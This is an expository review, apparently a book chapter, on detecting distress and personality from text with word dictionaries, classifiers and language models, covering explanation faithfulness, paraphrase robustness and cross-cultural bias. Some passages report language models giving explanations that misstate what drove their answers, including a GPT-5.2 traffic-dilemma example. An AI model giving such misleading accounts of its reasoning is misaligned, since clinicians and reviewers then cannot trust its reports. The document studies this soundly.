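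Dictionaries did somewhat better in a study of personality traits. In *FACET*, Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026) predicted questionnaire scores from life-story interviews with 1,332 people aged 55 to 64. When they added 75 dictionary features from LIWC and an emotion lexicon to a text embedding, the share of variation explained rose from 0.109 to 0.180 for conscientiousness and from 0.005 to 0.065 for agreeableness. It fell from 0.178 to 0.154 for extraversion and barely changed for the other two traits. The gains could be luck, since the study used one split of the data, with 266 test participants and no significance tests. If they are real, the dictionaries contain information that this embedding missed, but testing whether that information has anything to do with the category names would require substitutes like those Yeh and colleagues used.

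### Attributing a score to words

A fine-tuned classifier has no word list to read, so researchers calculate explanations afterwards. An attribution method gives each word a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. A common method, Integrated Gradients, moves in small steps from a blank input to the real text and adds up each word's influence along the way. The numbers sum to the difference between the outputs for the real text and the blank input.

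When words interact, a score can be divided among them in more than one reasonable way. Suppose a distress model scores a blank text 0, "not" alone 0, "happy" alone −1 and "not happy" +1. The Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing credit, averages a word's effect over every order of adding the words. Adding "not" first changes nothing and adding it second raises the score by 2, so its average effect is 1. Adding "happy" first lowers the score by 1 and adding it second raises the score by 1, so its average effect is 0. The explanation gives "not" all the credit and "happy" none, yet deleting "happy" would lower the score from 1 to 0. A reviewer who saw only "not" highlighted could easily misunderstand what produced the score.

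Researchers call an explanation faithful if it truthfully reflects how the model reached its output. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) separates this from accuracy, since a correct answer can come with a false explanation. A common test removes the highlighted words and measures the drop in the model's confidence. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) gives the formula:

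comprehensiveness = (confidence in full text − confidence without highlighted words) / confidence in full text

If removing the highlighted words lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.625, which suggests that the words mattered. A companion measure, sufficiency, uses only the highlighted words. If confidence then falls only from 0.80 to 0.76, those words are nearly enough to produce the prediction.

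Boulila and colleagues ran a removal test on Reddit posts about mental health. They combined three classifiers and looked at posts that the combination labelled correctly even though one classifier was wrong. For each post, they found the five words whose attributions differed most between the correct classifiers and the incorrect one. Removing those words made the combined label wrong for 58% of the posts, compared with 12% for random words, so the attributions did find words that affected the output. But the labels were forum names, so even a perfectly faithful explanation might highlight how people write in a forum rather than their psychological state.

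*Text speaks louder* (Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez, 2025) found a problem of this kind in classifiers for Myers-Briggs personality types, which describe traits rather than states and whose validity many psychologists doubt. The data came from a forum where people discuss their own types, and type names such as "INFP" were among the words most strongly linked to the labels. Masking all such terms (1.6% of the words) and retraining lowered the AUC for introversion against extraversion from 0.739 to 0.596, while masking the same number of random words lowered it only to 0.729. The original classifier relied heavily on people naming their type for its apparent ability to detect introversion.

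Removal tests can mislead because deleting words may make a text so unusual that the model's output changes for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that the model be trained on texts altered in the same way as those in the test, and that attributions predict the measured effects of the alterations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for large language models in particular, which can ignore the text and answer from general knowledge, or refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural.

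### Evidence passages and written rationales

A model can also highlight whole passages as evidence. *The 10th Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology* (2025) included a shared task in which teams extracted passages that reflected healthy or unhealthy mental states from social media posts. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) compares a model's passages with those that experts marked, and calls this a test of faithfulness. The comparison tests whether the model picks the same evidence as the experts, but faithfulness usually means that the evidence is what the model used to reach its classification. A model could classify a post by its slang and then highlight the sentence about hopelessness that any clinician would choose.

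Prompted language models can explain a rating in full sentences. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students checked 359 claims from a Llama model's rationales for 50 interview transcripts. They judged whether the patient's words supported each claim and whether the model's inference was correct. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.42 and 0.58 on a kappa-like scale. The researchers also planned to ask whether each claim overstated or understated the symptom, but they dropped the question because agreement in a pilot was only 0.04. A safety reviewer would probably find it just as hard to tell from a rationale whether a severity rating was too high.

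A rationale can be supported by the patient's words and still be unfaithful, because the model may have relied on something else. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes omissions, where the rationale leaves out information that influenced the model's answer, from false attributions, where it cites information that had no influence.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports that removing the patient's mental status on arrival from a clinical question changed a Claude model's answers more than removing anything else (an effect of 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the next largest). Yet the model's explanations never mentioned mental status and always mentioned vital signs. A doctor who read them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what mattered. The study used models from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

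Newer models give explanations that are useful on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

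gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, so the models seem to have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

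However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the second case wrong after reading them. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. None of the datasets contained mental-health text, and most were tables of facts, such as age and blood pressure, turned into sentences. The rating of a chat message may be harder to explain because the relevant signs are less distinct.

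### Naming the symptoms first

Another design makes the explanation part of the calculation. A model marks which symptoms a text expresses, and a simple rule turns the marks into a label. Because the rule uses only these marks, they are the reason for the label, but how the model produced them is still hidden.

Models sometimes mark the wrong symptoms. In *PAT* (2026), human checkers looked for a depression model's top-ranked symptom in the posts of 100 depressed users from each of two datasets. They found it for 90.0% of users in one dataset and 61.1% in the other. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction* that language models struggle to apply consistent criteria to most of the 21 symptoms in a standard questionnaire. Their method condenses labelled examples into short guidelines for each symptom, which a clinician can read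 and correct. It improved results most for rare symptoms.

*Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) compared this design with ordinary prompting on two sets of Reddit posts. In the symptoms-first version, the model marked each of nine depression symptoms as present, absent or unclear, and quoted the post for each one present. Posts with five or more symptoms present counted as severe, following the DSM-5 threshold for a major depressive episode. In another version, the model reasoned about symptoms in free text and then chose the label itself.

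The symptoms-first version was easier to check. For the two larger models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, at least 97.7% of the quotes appeared word for word in the post. When Chen repeated identical runs on 706 posts with these models, 21 and 29 labels changed under the symptoms-first version, compared with 105 and 132 under free-text reasoning. But the symptoms-first version agreed no better with the human labels, and it missed most of the severe cases. Of the 50 test posts labeled severe in the dataset drawn from depression and other mental-health forums, it missed 42 with each model, while free-text reasoning missed 16 with DeepSeek and 19 with Claude.

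The threshold of five makes sense only if someone has asked about all nine symptoms. A clinician asks about them all, but a person writing a post may mention only two or three, however ill they are. The models marked a symptom as absent in fewer than 1% of judgements, so nearly all the uncounted symptoms were marked unclear. A low count therefore means that the post gave little information about symptoms, even though the depression is labelled as mild.

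There is also reason to doubt the human labels in Chen's other dataset. Using clinical criteria, Chen found no depressive content in 13 of 25 posts labelled severe. A simple model that did not read the posts, and used only their source forum, votes, comment counts and an older stress label, matched the severity labels better than any language model prompted directly for a label. On such data, a method with readable and clinically sensible reasons could score badly because the labels reflect something other than clinical criteria.

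### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that any explanation simpler than a complex model must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the model would have to be just as complex. The person reading the explanation usually can't tell which inputs those are. She concluded that it is better to use a model whose actual rule is simple enough to read. Mayne and colleagues' results give the argument some force, since one misleading explanation in every 7 to 20 cases would be hard to accept in decisions about people at risk. A dictionary cannot mislead in this way, because the matched words are the whole reason for the score.

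The true reason for a score can still be a bad reason for a decision. As Yeh and colleagues put it, interpretable feature sets "are not self-validating explanations". LIWC's 2007 list scores the student's "lol i'm fine" message at 10% for positive emotion because of "lol". A reviewer who sees "positive emotion: high" on a dashboard may feel reassured and move on to the next case, while a reviewer who sees the matched word will probably ignore the score. Seeing the match could keep the label from misleading the reviewer, but only if the software shows it and the reviewer has time to look.

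False matches are easier to fix in a readable model, because anyone can see that "lol" is on the list and delete it. Readability helps much less with distress that people express without any listed word, which is common in short messages. Rudin's argument for readable models is also strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, where simple models often predict as well as complex ones. For text, good learned models are usually much more accurate than word lists, so insisting on a readable rule can mean missing more people in distress.

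Chen compared the fixed count with labels chosen by the models, using the same symptom records for both. The models wrote down the status of each of the nine symptoms and then chose a label, missing between 13 and 19 of the 50 severe posts. Applying the fixed count to the same records missed between 37 and 44. A safety team that let the model choose the label would catch far more severe cases, and reviewers could still check each symptom against the post, but they would have no readable rule for how the model got from the symptoms to the label.

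## Robustness to paraphrase

Even if a reviewer can trace a label to the words of a post, they don't know whether different wording would have changed the label. Someone who feels hopeless may say so, hint at it, joke about it or have an AI assistant tidy the message before sending it.

### Two tests and two measures

An invariance test rewords a text without changing the psychological state it expresses, so the score should stay the same. The score should change in a directional test, which keeps the words that a tool responds to but changes the meaning. Both names come from earlier test suites for language software, including *DECK* (2022), which had 23 tests for depression classifiers. Seventeen of these were directional, based mostly on the symptoms in a standard questionnaire.

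Two numbers summarise the results for a set of text pairs:

mean absolute change = sum of |score of text A − score of text B| / number of pairs

flip rate = pairs in which the decision changes / number of pairs

Suppose an invented dictionary contains only "hopeless" and "die", and a program flags any text in which more than 5% of the words match.

| Test | Text A | Text B | Change in points | Decision |
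|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | "I feel hopeless" (1/3, 33.3%) | "I can't see this getting better" (0/6, 0%) | 33.3 | Flips |
| Invariance | "I feel hopeless" (1/3, 33.3%) | "I'm feeling hopeless" (1/3, 33.3%) | 0 | Holds |
| Directional | "This pain is so bad I could die" (1/8, 12.5%) | "This cake is so good I could die" (1/8, 12.5%) | 0 | Holds |
| Directional | "I feel hopeless" (1/3, 33.3%) | "I never feel hopeless" (1/4, 25%) | 8.3 | Holds |

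For the invariance pairs, the mean absolute change is 16.7 points and the flip rate is 50%, but both should be zero. For the directional pairs, the mean absolute change is 4.2 points and the flip rate is zero, but every decision should have flipped. A researcher needs both tests, because a program that gave every text the same score would pass any invariance test.

Mean absolute change depends on each tool's scale, so changes in a dictionary's percentage points can be compared with changes in a classifier's probabilities only after each is divided by that tool's standard deviation on ordinary texts. Flip rates need no conversion, but they rise when many texts score close to the cutoff.

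A context-sensitive classifier should score "I can't see this getting better" about as high as "I feel hopeless", and give the cake sentence a low score. It may still get both wrong if it learned from forum posts where "die" appeared mostly in suicidal posts and "better" mostly in cheerful ones. People also write "I can't see this getting better" about the weather or a bad knee, so a low score for that sentence is reasonable unless the classifier can also use the earlier messages.

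Prompted models also need a baseline, since their answers can change even when the text and instructions stay the same. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured one in a study of ethical decisions about clinical cases. It repeated each case unchanged, took the model's majority decision, and counted how often later answers departed from it. The rate was 3% for identical text and below 9% at all five levels of paraphrase, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reversing the ethical content of a case raised the rate sharply. The three leading models tested therefore gave stable answers under paraphrase and responded when the ethical content changed, although ethical choices in a written case may be easier to keep stable than ratings of someone's mood.

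### Typing errors, missing words and synonyms

*Beyond Semantics* (2026) added typing errors to mental-health texts by giving each character a 5% to 25% chance of deletion, insertion, substitution or swapping. Every classifier it tested became less accurate as the errors increased. A dictionary that needs exact matches would have suffered badly. The eight letters of "hopeless" all escape with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 8, or 66%, at the lowest error rate and only 10% at the highest. (Few people mistype a quarter of their letters.)

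Other changes did less damage. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) removed or replaced words in three test sets for depression, and the accuracy of a BERT classifier fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The share of decisions that flipped can be larger than the fall in accuracy, because some wrong decisions become right. In the set with the largest fall, 4.1% of decisions were wrong before the replacement and 5.6% after it, so between 1.5% and 9.7% of decisions flipped. *Evaluating Document-Tuned Transformer Representations for Person-level Mental Health Assessment* (2026) tested two types of embedding for estimating depression scores against deletions, typing errors, synonyms and translation into another language and back. In most cases neither type was more robust.

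Results depend greatly on which words a test removes. Boulila and colleagues masked the names of conditions, such as "anxiety", in the Reddit posts that their three combined classifiers sorted. Nearly half of the posts contained such a name. Macro-F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.75, about the same as a simple word-frequency classifier scored on unmasked posts. F1 for schizophrenia fell from 0.76 to 0.54, while F1 for suicidal thinking barely changed, at 0.97. As in other removal tests, the masking itself may explain some of the fall. Macro-F1 was 0.79 on posts that never named a condition, so the classifiers did use context, but for some conditions they also depended heavily on the writer naming the problem.

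*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of word-based and contextual models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Paraphrasing changed 15% to 17% of predictions from models that used unordered words or an older type of neural network, and a smaller share of predictions from transformers. The earlier work didn't check that every paraphrase kept the meaning, so some of the changed predictions may have been correct.

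An average flip rate can also hide differences between labels. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for unsafe content, on paraphrased texts. Paraphrasing flipped less than 1% of confident "safe" labels but between 36% and 75% of confident "unsafe" labels. Some of the higher rates are round figures (50%, 60% and 75%), which suggests that there were few such texts and that the exact rates are unreliable. The direction is still worrying for anyone who screens for distress, because each of those flips relabels a flagged text as safe.

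Negation is a directional test, and Lin's reversed statement about working with a therapist showed that cosine similarity can fail it.

### Distress without the usual words

To test emotion without emotion words, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) uses 192 short stories written by a clinical psychologist. Each conveys one of eight emotions through events alone and has a neutral version with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one story, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%.

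The NRC Emotion Lexicon, a dictionary of about 14,000 words, matched slightly fewer emotion words in the emotional stories (6.0%) than in the neutral ones (7.1%). Scores from VADER, a sentiment dictionary with some grammatical rules, did differ, but the typical score was slightly positive for grief and clearly negative for amazement. The study's design partly caused these failures, because the psychologist rewrote any story in which the NRC list or VADER flagged emotional vocabulary. The results show that a dictionary can miss strong emotion completely, but not how often this happens in ordinary writing.

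A fine-tuned transformer gave the emotional stories an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for the neutral versions. But it identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the emotional stories, below the 14.3% expected by chance, and it tended to label them as disgust. On texts that contained emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time. Larger models seem to do better. In Keeman's earlier work, simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of six language models separated emotional from neutral stories perfectly, and they identified the emotion almost as well in texts without emotion words as in texts with them.

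Suicidal thinking is a harder case because hints of it can be vague even to a friend. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit posts, in which suicidal writers mostly expressed such thoughts openly, with 1,605 texts that only hinted at them.

| Method | Recall, Reddit | F1, Reddit | Recall, hints |
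|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.7% | 97.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 84.8% | 85.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5, sceptical prompt | 89.9% | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5, highly sensitive prompt | 99.98% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced prompt | 90.5% | 91.9% | 94.0% |

With the sensitive prompt, GPT-5 must have flagged about four in five of the harmless Reddit posts, because its recall of 99.98% and F1 of 71.0% imply a precision of about 55%, and half of the posts were suicidal. Every text in the set of hints counts as suicidal, so a program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% there. With the balanced prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, found far more hints than GPT-5, so GPT-5's low recall is probably due more to a high threshold for flagging texts than to an inability to understand hints.

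BERT's recall may also have fallen because the hints averaged 420 tokens and BERT used at most 256. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) describes how researchers generated the hints by instructing a language model to write casually about wanting to disappear without mentioning death directly. No suicidal person wrote them, so high recall means that a classifier recognises the kind of hint a language model generates.

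### Slang and coded expressions

People also change their vocabulary in everyday writing. Some social media users write "unalive" for "kill", partly to get past moderation filters. Suppose 2% of posts contain a listed word for suicide, and users then switch to an unlisted term in a quarter of those posts. The dictionary's figure falls to 1.5% even though just as many posts mention suicide, and the drop could be mistaken for an improvement in mental health.

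A learned classifier may handle slang and coded expressions better than a word-count dictionary, because a model such as BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces and uses the rest of the sentence as context. This doesn't help when the coded expression is an ordinary word in an ordinary sentence, or when the whole message is one emoji. A language model may recognize slang that appears in its training data, but not slang that teenagers began using afterward.

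Dictionaries are easier to repair than classifiers. Adding "unalive" to a dictionary changes only the scores of texts that contain the word, whereas retraining a classifier can change the score of any text. In both cases, researchers have to rescore the old texts before comparing them with new ones. They also have to notice the problem, and a score can fall either because people feel better or because their vocabulary has changed. They can check by having people label a fresh sample of texts at regular intervals, including texts that the tool did not flag.

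Publishing a word list makes errors in it easier to fix, but it also helps people avoid the listed words. Keeping a classifier secret gives limited protection, because people can learn what it flags by trial and error.

### Text rewritten by an AI assistant

Writing assistants reword text even for people who aren't trying to hide anything. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites estimates that about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator showed signs of AI assistance by late 2024. The figure was about 38% for posts on question-and-answer and blogging sites, but under 3% for Reddit.

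These edits affect the words that dictionaries count. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories averaging 244 words. When the prompt asked for a general improvement, the shares of function words and first-person pronouns fell by 8.4% and 8.6%, while the share of emotion words rose by 14.4%. Each measure moved in the same direction for all three models. If a team treats frequent first-person pronouns and frequent negative emotion words as signs of depression, rewriting may weaken the first sign and strengthen the second.

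Essays can change far more. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when told to make minimal edits. Under general revision, they also increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. When the students revised their own essays after the same expert feedback, most of these measures changed by less than 5%. Models probably removed fewer pronouns from van Nuenen's stories because it is hard to tell a story about oneself without "I".

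The students' revisions fit Eichstaedt and colleagues' claim that people don't consciously monitor their function words, although nobody asked the students to change their pronouns, so the revisions don't test whether they could have. The claim is about people's self-control, so it doesn't imply that function words will stay the same when software does the rewriting. When van Nuenen's prompt told the models to preserve the author's voice, the effect of rewriting on emotion words shrank by about 55%, but the effect on function words and first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%.

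An 8.6% fall in pronoun counts can bias comparisons between groups, even though counts in a 500-word text typically vary by about 13% by chance. Averaging over many texts reduces this chance variation but does not remove a consistent shift in one direction. If one group uses writing assistants more than another, a comparison of their pronoun counts will show a difference unrelated to their psychological states.

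Classifiers that infer psychological traits lose accuracy when language models paraphrase the text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers on original texts and applied them to versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro. Average F1 for personality fell from 0.658 to 0.602. Guessing would have scored 0.514, so the classifiers lost about 39% of their advantage over guessing. For empathy, they lost 47% of that advantage.

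Sourati and colleagues also report that rewriting erased many known links between LIWC categories and traits, but some of these changes are tiny. The correlation between pronouns and extraversion fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant. The much stronger correlation between negative emotion words and neuroticism remained, at 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

The effect of paraphrase on measures of temporary states depends on the state and on the model that rewrites the text. Chen and Chen asked four open models to polish messages while keeping their meaning, then scored the results with classifiers trained on original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the classifier's score and the human rating of the original fell from 0.83 to 0.35 for toxicity, but only from 0.58 to 0.50 for distress. Qwen3-14B changed about 10% of the words, compared with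 36% for Llama, and left the correlation for distress intact. Hostility seems to depend more on words that polishing removes, since Llama deleted the profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any. In a simulation in which half of the senders used Llama, ranking senders by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished their messages.

The loss of correlation for distress is uncertain, because the test used only 372 essays. The rise in distress scores may matter more. After Llama polished the essays, the calmest fifth scored 0.61 standard deviations higher for distress and the most distressed fifth scored 0.27 higher, which narrowed the gap between them by about a third of a standard deviation. A cutoff chosen on unaided writing would therefore flag more calm people. Raising the cutoff could reduce these false alarms but wouldn't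 restore the gap. Chen and Chen also retrained the classifier on polished text, which recovered 39% of the lost correlation for toxicity and none of it for distress. A service that has the writer's own draft could avoid the problem by scoring that draft.

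## Transfer across languages, cultures and social groups

Two people in the same psychological state might use different words because they speak different languages or dialects, or learned different habits for talking about feelings. A dictionary or classifier that works for one group may therefore work badly for another. The problem won't show up in its overall accuracy if most of the test texts came from the first group.

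### Measurement invariance

A measure is invariant if people in the same state get the same distribution of scores whatever their group. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given",

P(score | state, group) = P(score | state)

for every group. Groups can still have different average scores, since one may contain more people in distress. But two equally distressed people must have the same chance of a high score, whichever group each belongs to.

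A dictionary can fail to transfer to a group because it lacks words that the group uses, or because the group gives the listed words other meanings. Adding or deleting words can fix both problems. A group that expresses the state in some other way is harder to deal with, because researchers first have to find out how the group expresses it. Learned classifiers can fail for the same reasons if their training texts and labels come mostly from one group.

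Testing for invariance across groups requires comparing people known to be in the same psychological state. That state has to be identified with another measure, such as a questionnaire, which may not be invariant either. If one group is more reluctant to report low mood, equal questionnaire scores won't mean equal depression.

### Translated dictionaries

In *Beyond English*, Kučera and Mehl (2022) describe several ways to adapt LIWC to another language. The Serbian and Romanian teams translated the English list word by word under supervision, and a Dutch team used machine translation. Others started from existing word collections, an older version or the dictionary of a closely related language. Some categories can't be carried over. Serbian has no articles, for example, so its version has no article category.

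The usual check is to run the English and translated versions on matching texts in the two languages and correlate the category scores.

| Language | Texts compared | Average correlation with English LIWC | Share of words recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | more than 5,000 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Spanish | 83 | 0.65 | 66% |
| Serbian | 141 | 0.65 | 70% |
| Romanian | 35 books | 0.52 | 67% |

The English list recognised 87% of words and the French one only 54%. The average correlations between translations and the original also combine very different results. Between the Romanian and English versions, the correlation was 0.93 for first-person singular pronouns, but 11 of 18 grammatical categories had no significant correlation (with 35 books, a correlation must exceed about 0.33 to be significant). Even a perfect correlation would show only that the translation behaves like the original, including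 its mistakes. The developers of some versions, including the Arabic and Turkish ones, published no validation results.

Grammatical differences between languages cause problems that changing the words in a dictionary cannot fix. The English phrase "also in my cars" has four words, one of them a first-person pronoun, so its pronoun score is 25%. Finnish expresses the whole phrase in one word, with a suffix for "my", so a simple word list finds no pronoun. Spanish speakers usually leave out "yo" ("I") and say "tengo hambre" for "I am hungry".

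Coverage, the share of a text's words that appear in the dictionary, varied just as much in Yeh and colleagues' depression study, which found little or no gain from adding LIWC to a classifier. The dictionary contained 95.6% of the words in both sets of English interviews, but 82.4%, 72.3% and 82.8% in the three Chinese collections. Short texts don't explain the gap, because coverage was lowest in a collection whose transcripts averaged about 700 words and higher in one with transcripts of about 100 words. One possible cause is that written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software must first divide the text, and a wrong division can produce a word that isn't in the dictionary. Yeh and colleagues decided not to compare LIWC values across the two languages.

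Coverage, the share of a text's words that a dictionary recognises, is only a rough warning sign. Function words make up most of a text, so a dictionary could recognise 95% of words and still miss a community's usual words for sadness. The relevant figure is the share of sadness words that it recognises. Suppose two equally sad people write in different languages, and sadness words make up 2% of each text. If the dictionary recognises 90% of those words in the first language and 60% in the second, the first writer scores 1.8% and the second 1.2%.

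Kučera and Mehl suggest standardising scores within each language by subtracting that language's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This would remove artificial gaps between languages, but also any real difference in average mood between the populations, so it is better suited to comparing people who share a language than to comparing countries.

Another option is to translate the texts into English and use the English dictionary. In studies that Kučera and Mehl cite, this worked better than a translated dictionary for Dutch, German and Spanish. Translation also adds pronouns that the original leaves out, as when the Spanish "tengo hambre" becomes "I am hungry". But English grammar requires these pronouns, so they are not evidence of the writer's focus on themselves.

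### Listed words with other meanings

A correct translation can still have a different emotional meaning. Kučera and Mehl describe a study of nearly 2,500 languages in which words for anger were closer in meaning to words for envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and to words for pride in Austronesian languages.

Meanings also vary within a language. *Evaluating the Validity of Simplified Chinese Version of LIWC* (Zhao, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) compared dictionary scores with the ratings of three trained readers. The texts were 60 blogs, 60 news commentaries and a month of posts from each of 60 users of Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. For the death category, the correlation with readers was 0.83 in the commentaries and 0.73 in the blogs, but only 0.22 (not significant) on Weibo, where death words were most common. Weibo users can write the character for "death"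 to express a strong attitude, as in the English "so good I could die". The dictionary counted such uses, but the readers ignored them.

Regional differences in word use can reverse the sign of a correlation. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) scored over a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties and compared the results with 1.73 million survey responses. Counties whose tweets contained more LIWC positive emotion words reported lower life satisfaction (r = −0.21). The correlation was slightly more negative (r = −0.27) for another word list, based on people's ratings of 10,000 common words from sad to happy. Counties whose tweets contained more LIWC negative emotion words also reported lower life satisfaction, as expected.

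Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the positive emotion matches. Removing them changed the category's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. The misleading words were more common in the South and Southeast, and their use overlapped with income differences. Neither reweighting the data to match the census nor comparing only counties in the same state changed the results much, but controlling for income and education removed some of the correlations that had the wrong sign.

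A score based on positive words can correctly identify the happier of two neighbours but still rank their counties in the wrong order. Suppose that, in two counties, the share of positive words is one percentage point higher in happy residents' writing than in their unhappy neighbours'. In county A, the share for unhappy residents is 3%, and 60% of residents are happy. In county B, where people say "lol" and "love" more, the share for unhappy residents is 4%, and 40% of residents are happy. The averages are 3 + 0.6 = 3.6% in A and 4 + 0.4 = 4.4% in B, so the less happy county scores higher. A company that tracks the average mood of its users could make the same mistake if its mix of users changed from one month to the next.

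Jaidka and colleagues also tried supervised models, which consistently correlated with the survey in the expected direction. The best reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, but unlike the dictionaries, it was trained on county tweets paired with the same survey's results. A sentiment model trained on labelled sentences also correlated in the expected direction, without using any county data. A model that learned weights for 73 LIWC categories did nearly as well as the best one, so the problem was not counting words but treating the positive emotion category as a measure of happiness.

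The supervised models may partly measure wealth. People in prosperous counties mention "taxes" and "mortgages" more often, so a model can learn to treat these words as signs of well-being. An index of income and education alone correlated at 0.59 with life satisfaction. A model that relies on such words could rank counties well and still miss a sudden drop in mood in a rich county.

For individuals, every method's scores correlated weakly with well-being. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, the correlation was 0.04 for LIWC positive emotion and below 0.25 for the learned methods.

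### Language models in twelve languages

Prompted language models don't need a translated word list. In 2024, Rathje and colleagues tested three versions of GPT on nearly 48,000 human-labelled texts in 12 languages. The study's often-quoted comparison with dictionaries used only 213 English news headlines. On these headlines, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, depending on the emotion, while the dictionaries' scores correlated at 0.22 to 0.30.

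On tweets in eight African languages, labelled positive, negative or neutral, the average F1 was 0.46 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.52 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models fine-tuned on similar tweets averaged 0.72. Over the three GPT versions, F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.65 in Amharic, but only from 0.28 to 0.45 in Tsonga, which has about 7 million speakers. Current models probably do better, though the languages with the least training text may still lag.

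These figures don't test invariance. Each language had its own tweets and its own annotators, so a low F1 in Tsonga might come from harder tweets or less consistent labels. Two languages could also have the same F1 even if the model overestimated negative feeling in one and underestimated it in the other. A stricter test would use the same messages in every language, after native speakers had confirmed that each version expresses the same state.

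Annotators' cultural values can also affect how often a model agrees with them. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, by Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's labels for moral language in 2,983 social media posts with those of individual annotators. The odds of agreement were 142% higher with individualistic annotators and 30% lower with collectivist ones. The sizes of these effects are hard to trust, because in the same analysis the odds rose more than 300-fold for annotators who placed more value on care. If the direction is right, a team that validated the model with mostly individualistic annotators would overestimate how well it reflects other people's judgements.

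### Anger in African American English

Dialect can also change the results for speakers of the same language. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion tools on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half had many features of African American Vernacular English, such as "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"). Three African American annotators who speak the dialect labelled those tweets, and a larger, mixed group labelled the rest.

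SpanEmo, a popular classifier built on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60% of non-angry tweets with many. The table compares it with the other three tools that performed reasonably well.

| Tool | Average F1, all emotions | False anger rate, many dialect features ÷ few |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 2.8 |
| Latimer (a GPT model fine-tuned on more diverse texts) | 0.56 | 2.6 |
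| RoBERTa, trained on 27 emotions | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| SpanEmo | 0.45 | 2.3 |

The most accurate tool had the largest ratio, although its overall false anger rate was much lower than SpanEmo's. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in tweets with many dialect features. Fine-tuning on diverse texts made little difference.

Profanity seems to be part of the reason. Speakers of the dialect use some swear words as intensifiers or in place of pronouns, without hostility. Labels from the tools and from annotators who don't speak the dialect followed these words more closely than labels from annotators who do. A classifier trained on outsiders' labels could therefore learn to misread the dialect in the same way.

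The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only three annotators from the community and one or two labels for each of their tweets. But these annotators generally found more anger than the others, which should have reduced false alarms. The NRC Emotion Lexicon performed so badly, with an F1 of 0.18, that Dorn and colleagues left it out of the comparison of false alarms, so the study doesn't show that dictionaries avoid the problem.

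Across 2.7 million tweets, predicted anger was higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (r = 0.27). Some of this correlation could reflect real differences in mood, but the labelled sample suggests that tweets falsely classified as angry also contribute to it. A map of the predictions would therefore show neighbourhoods as angry where people may just be joking.

### Depression without "I"

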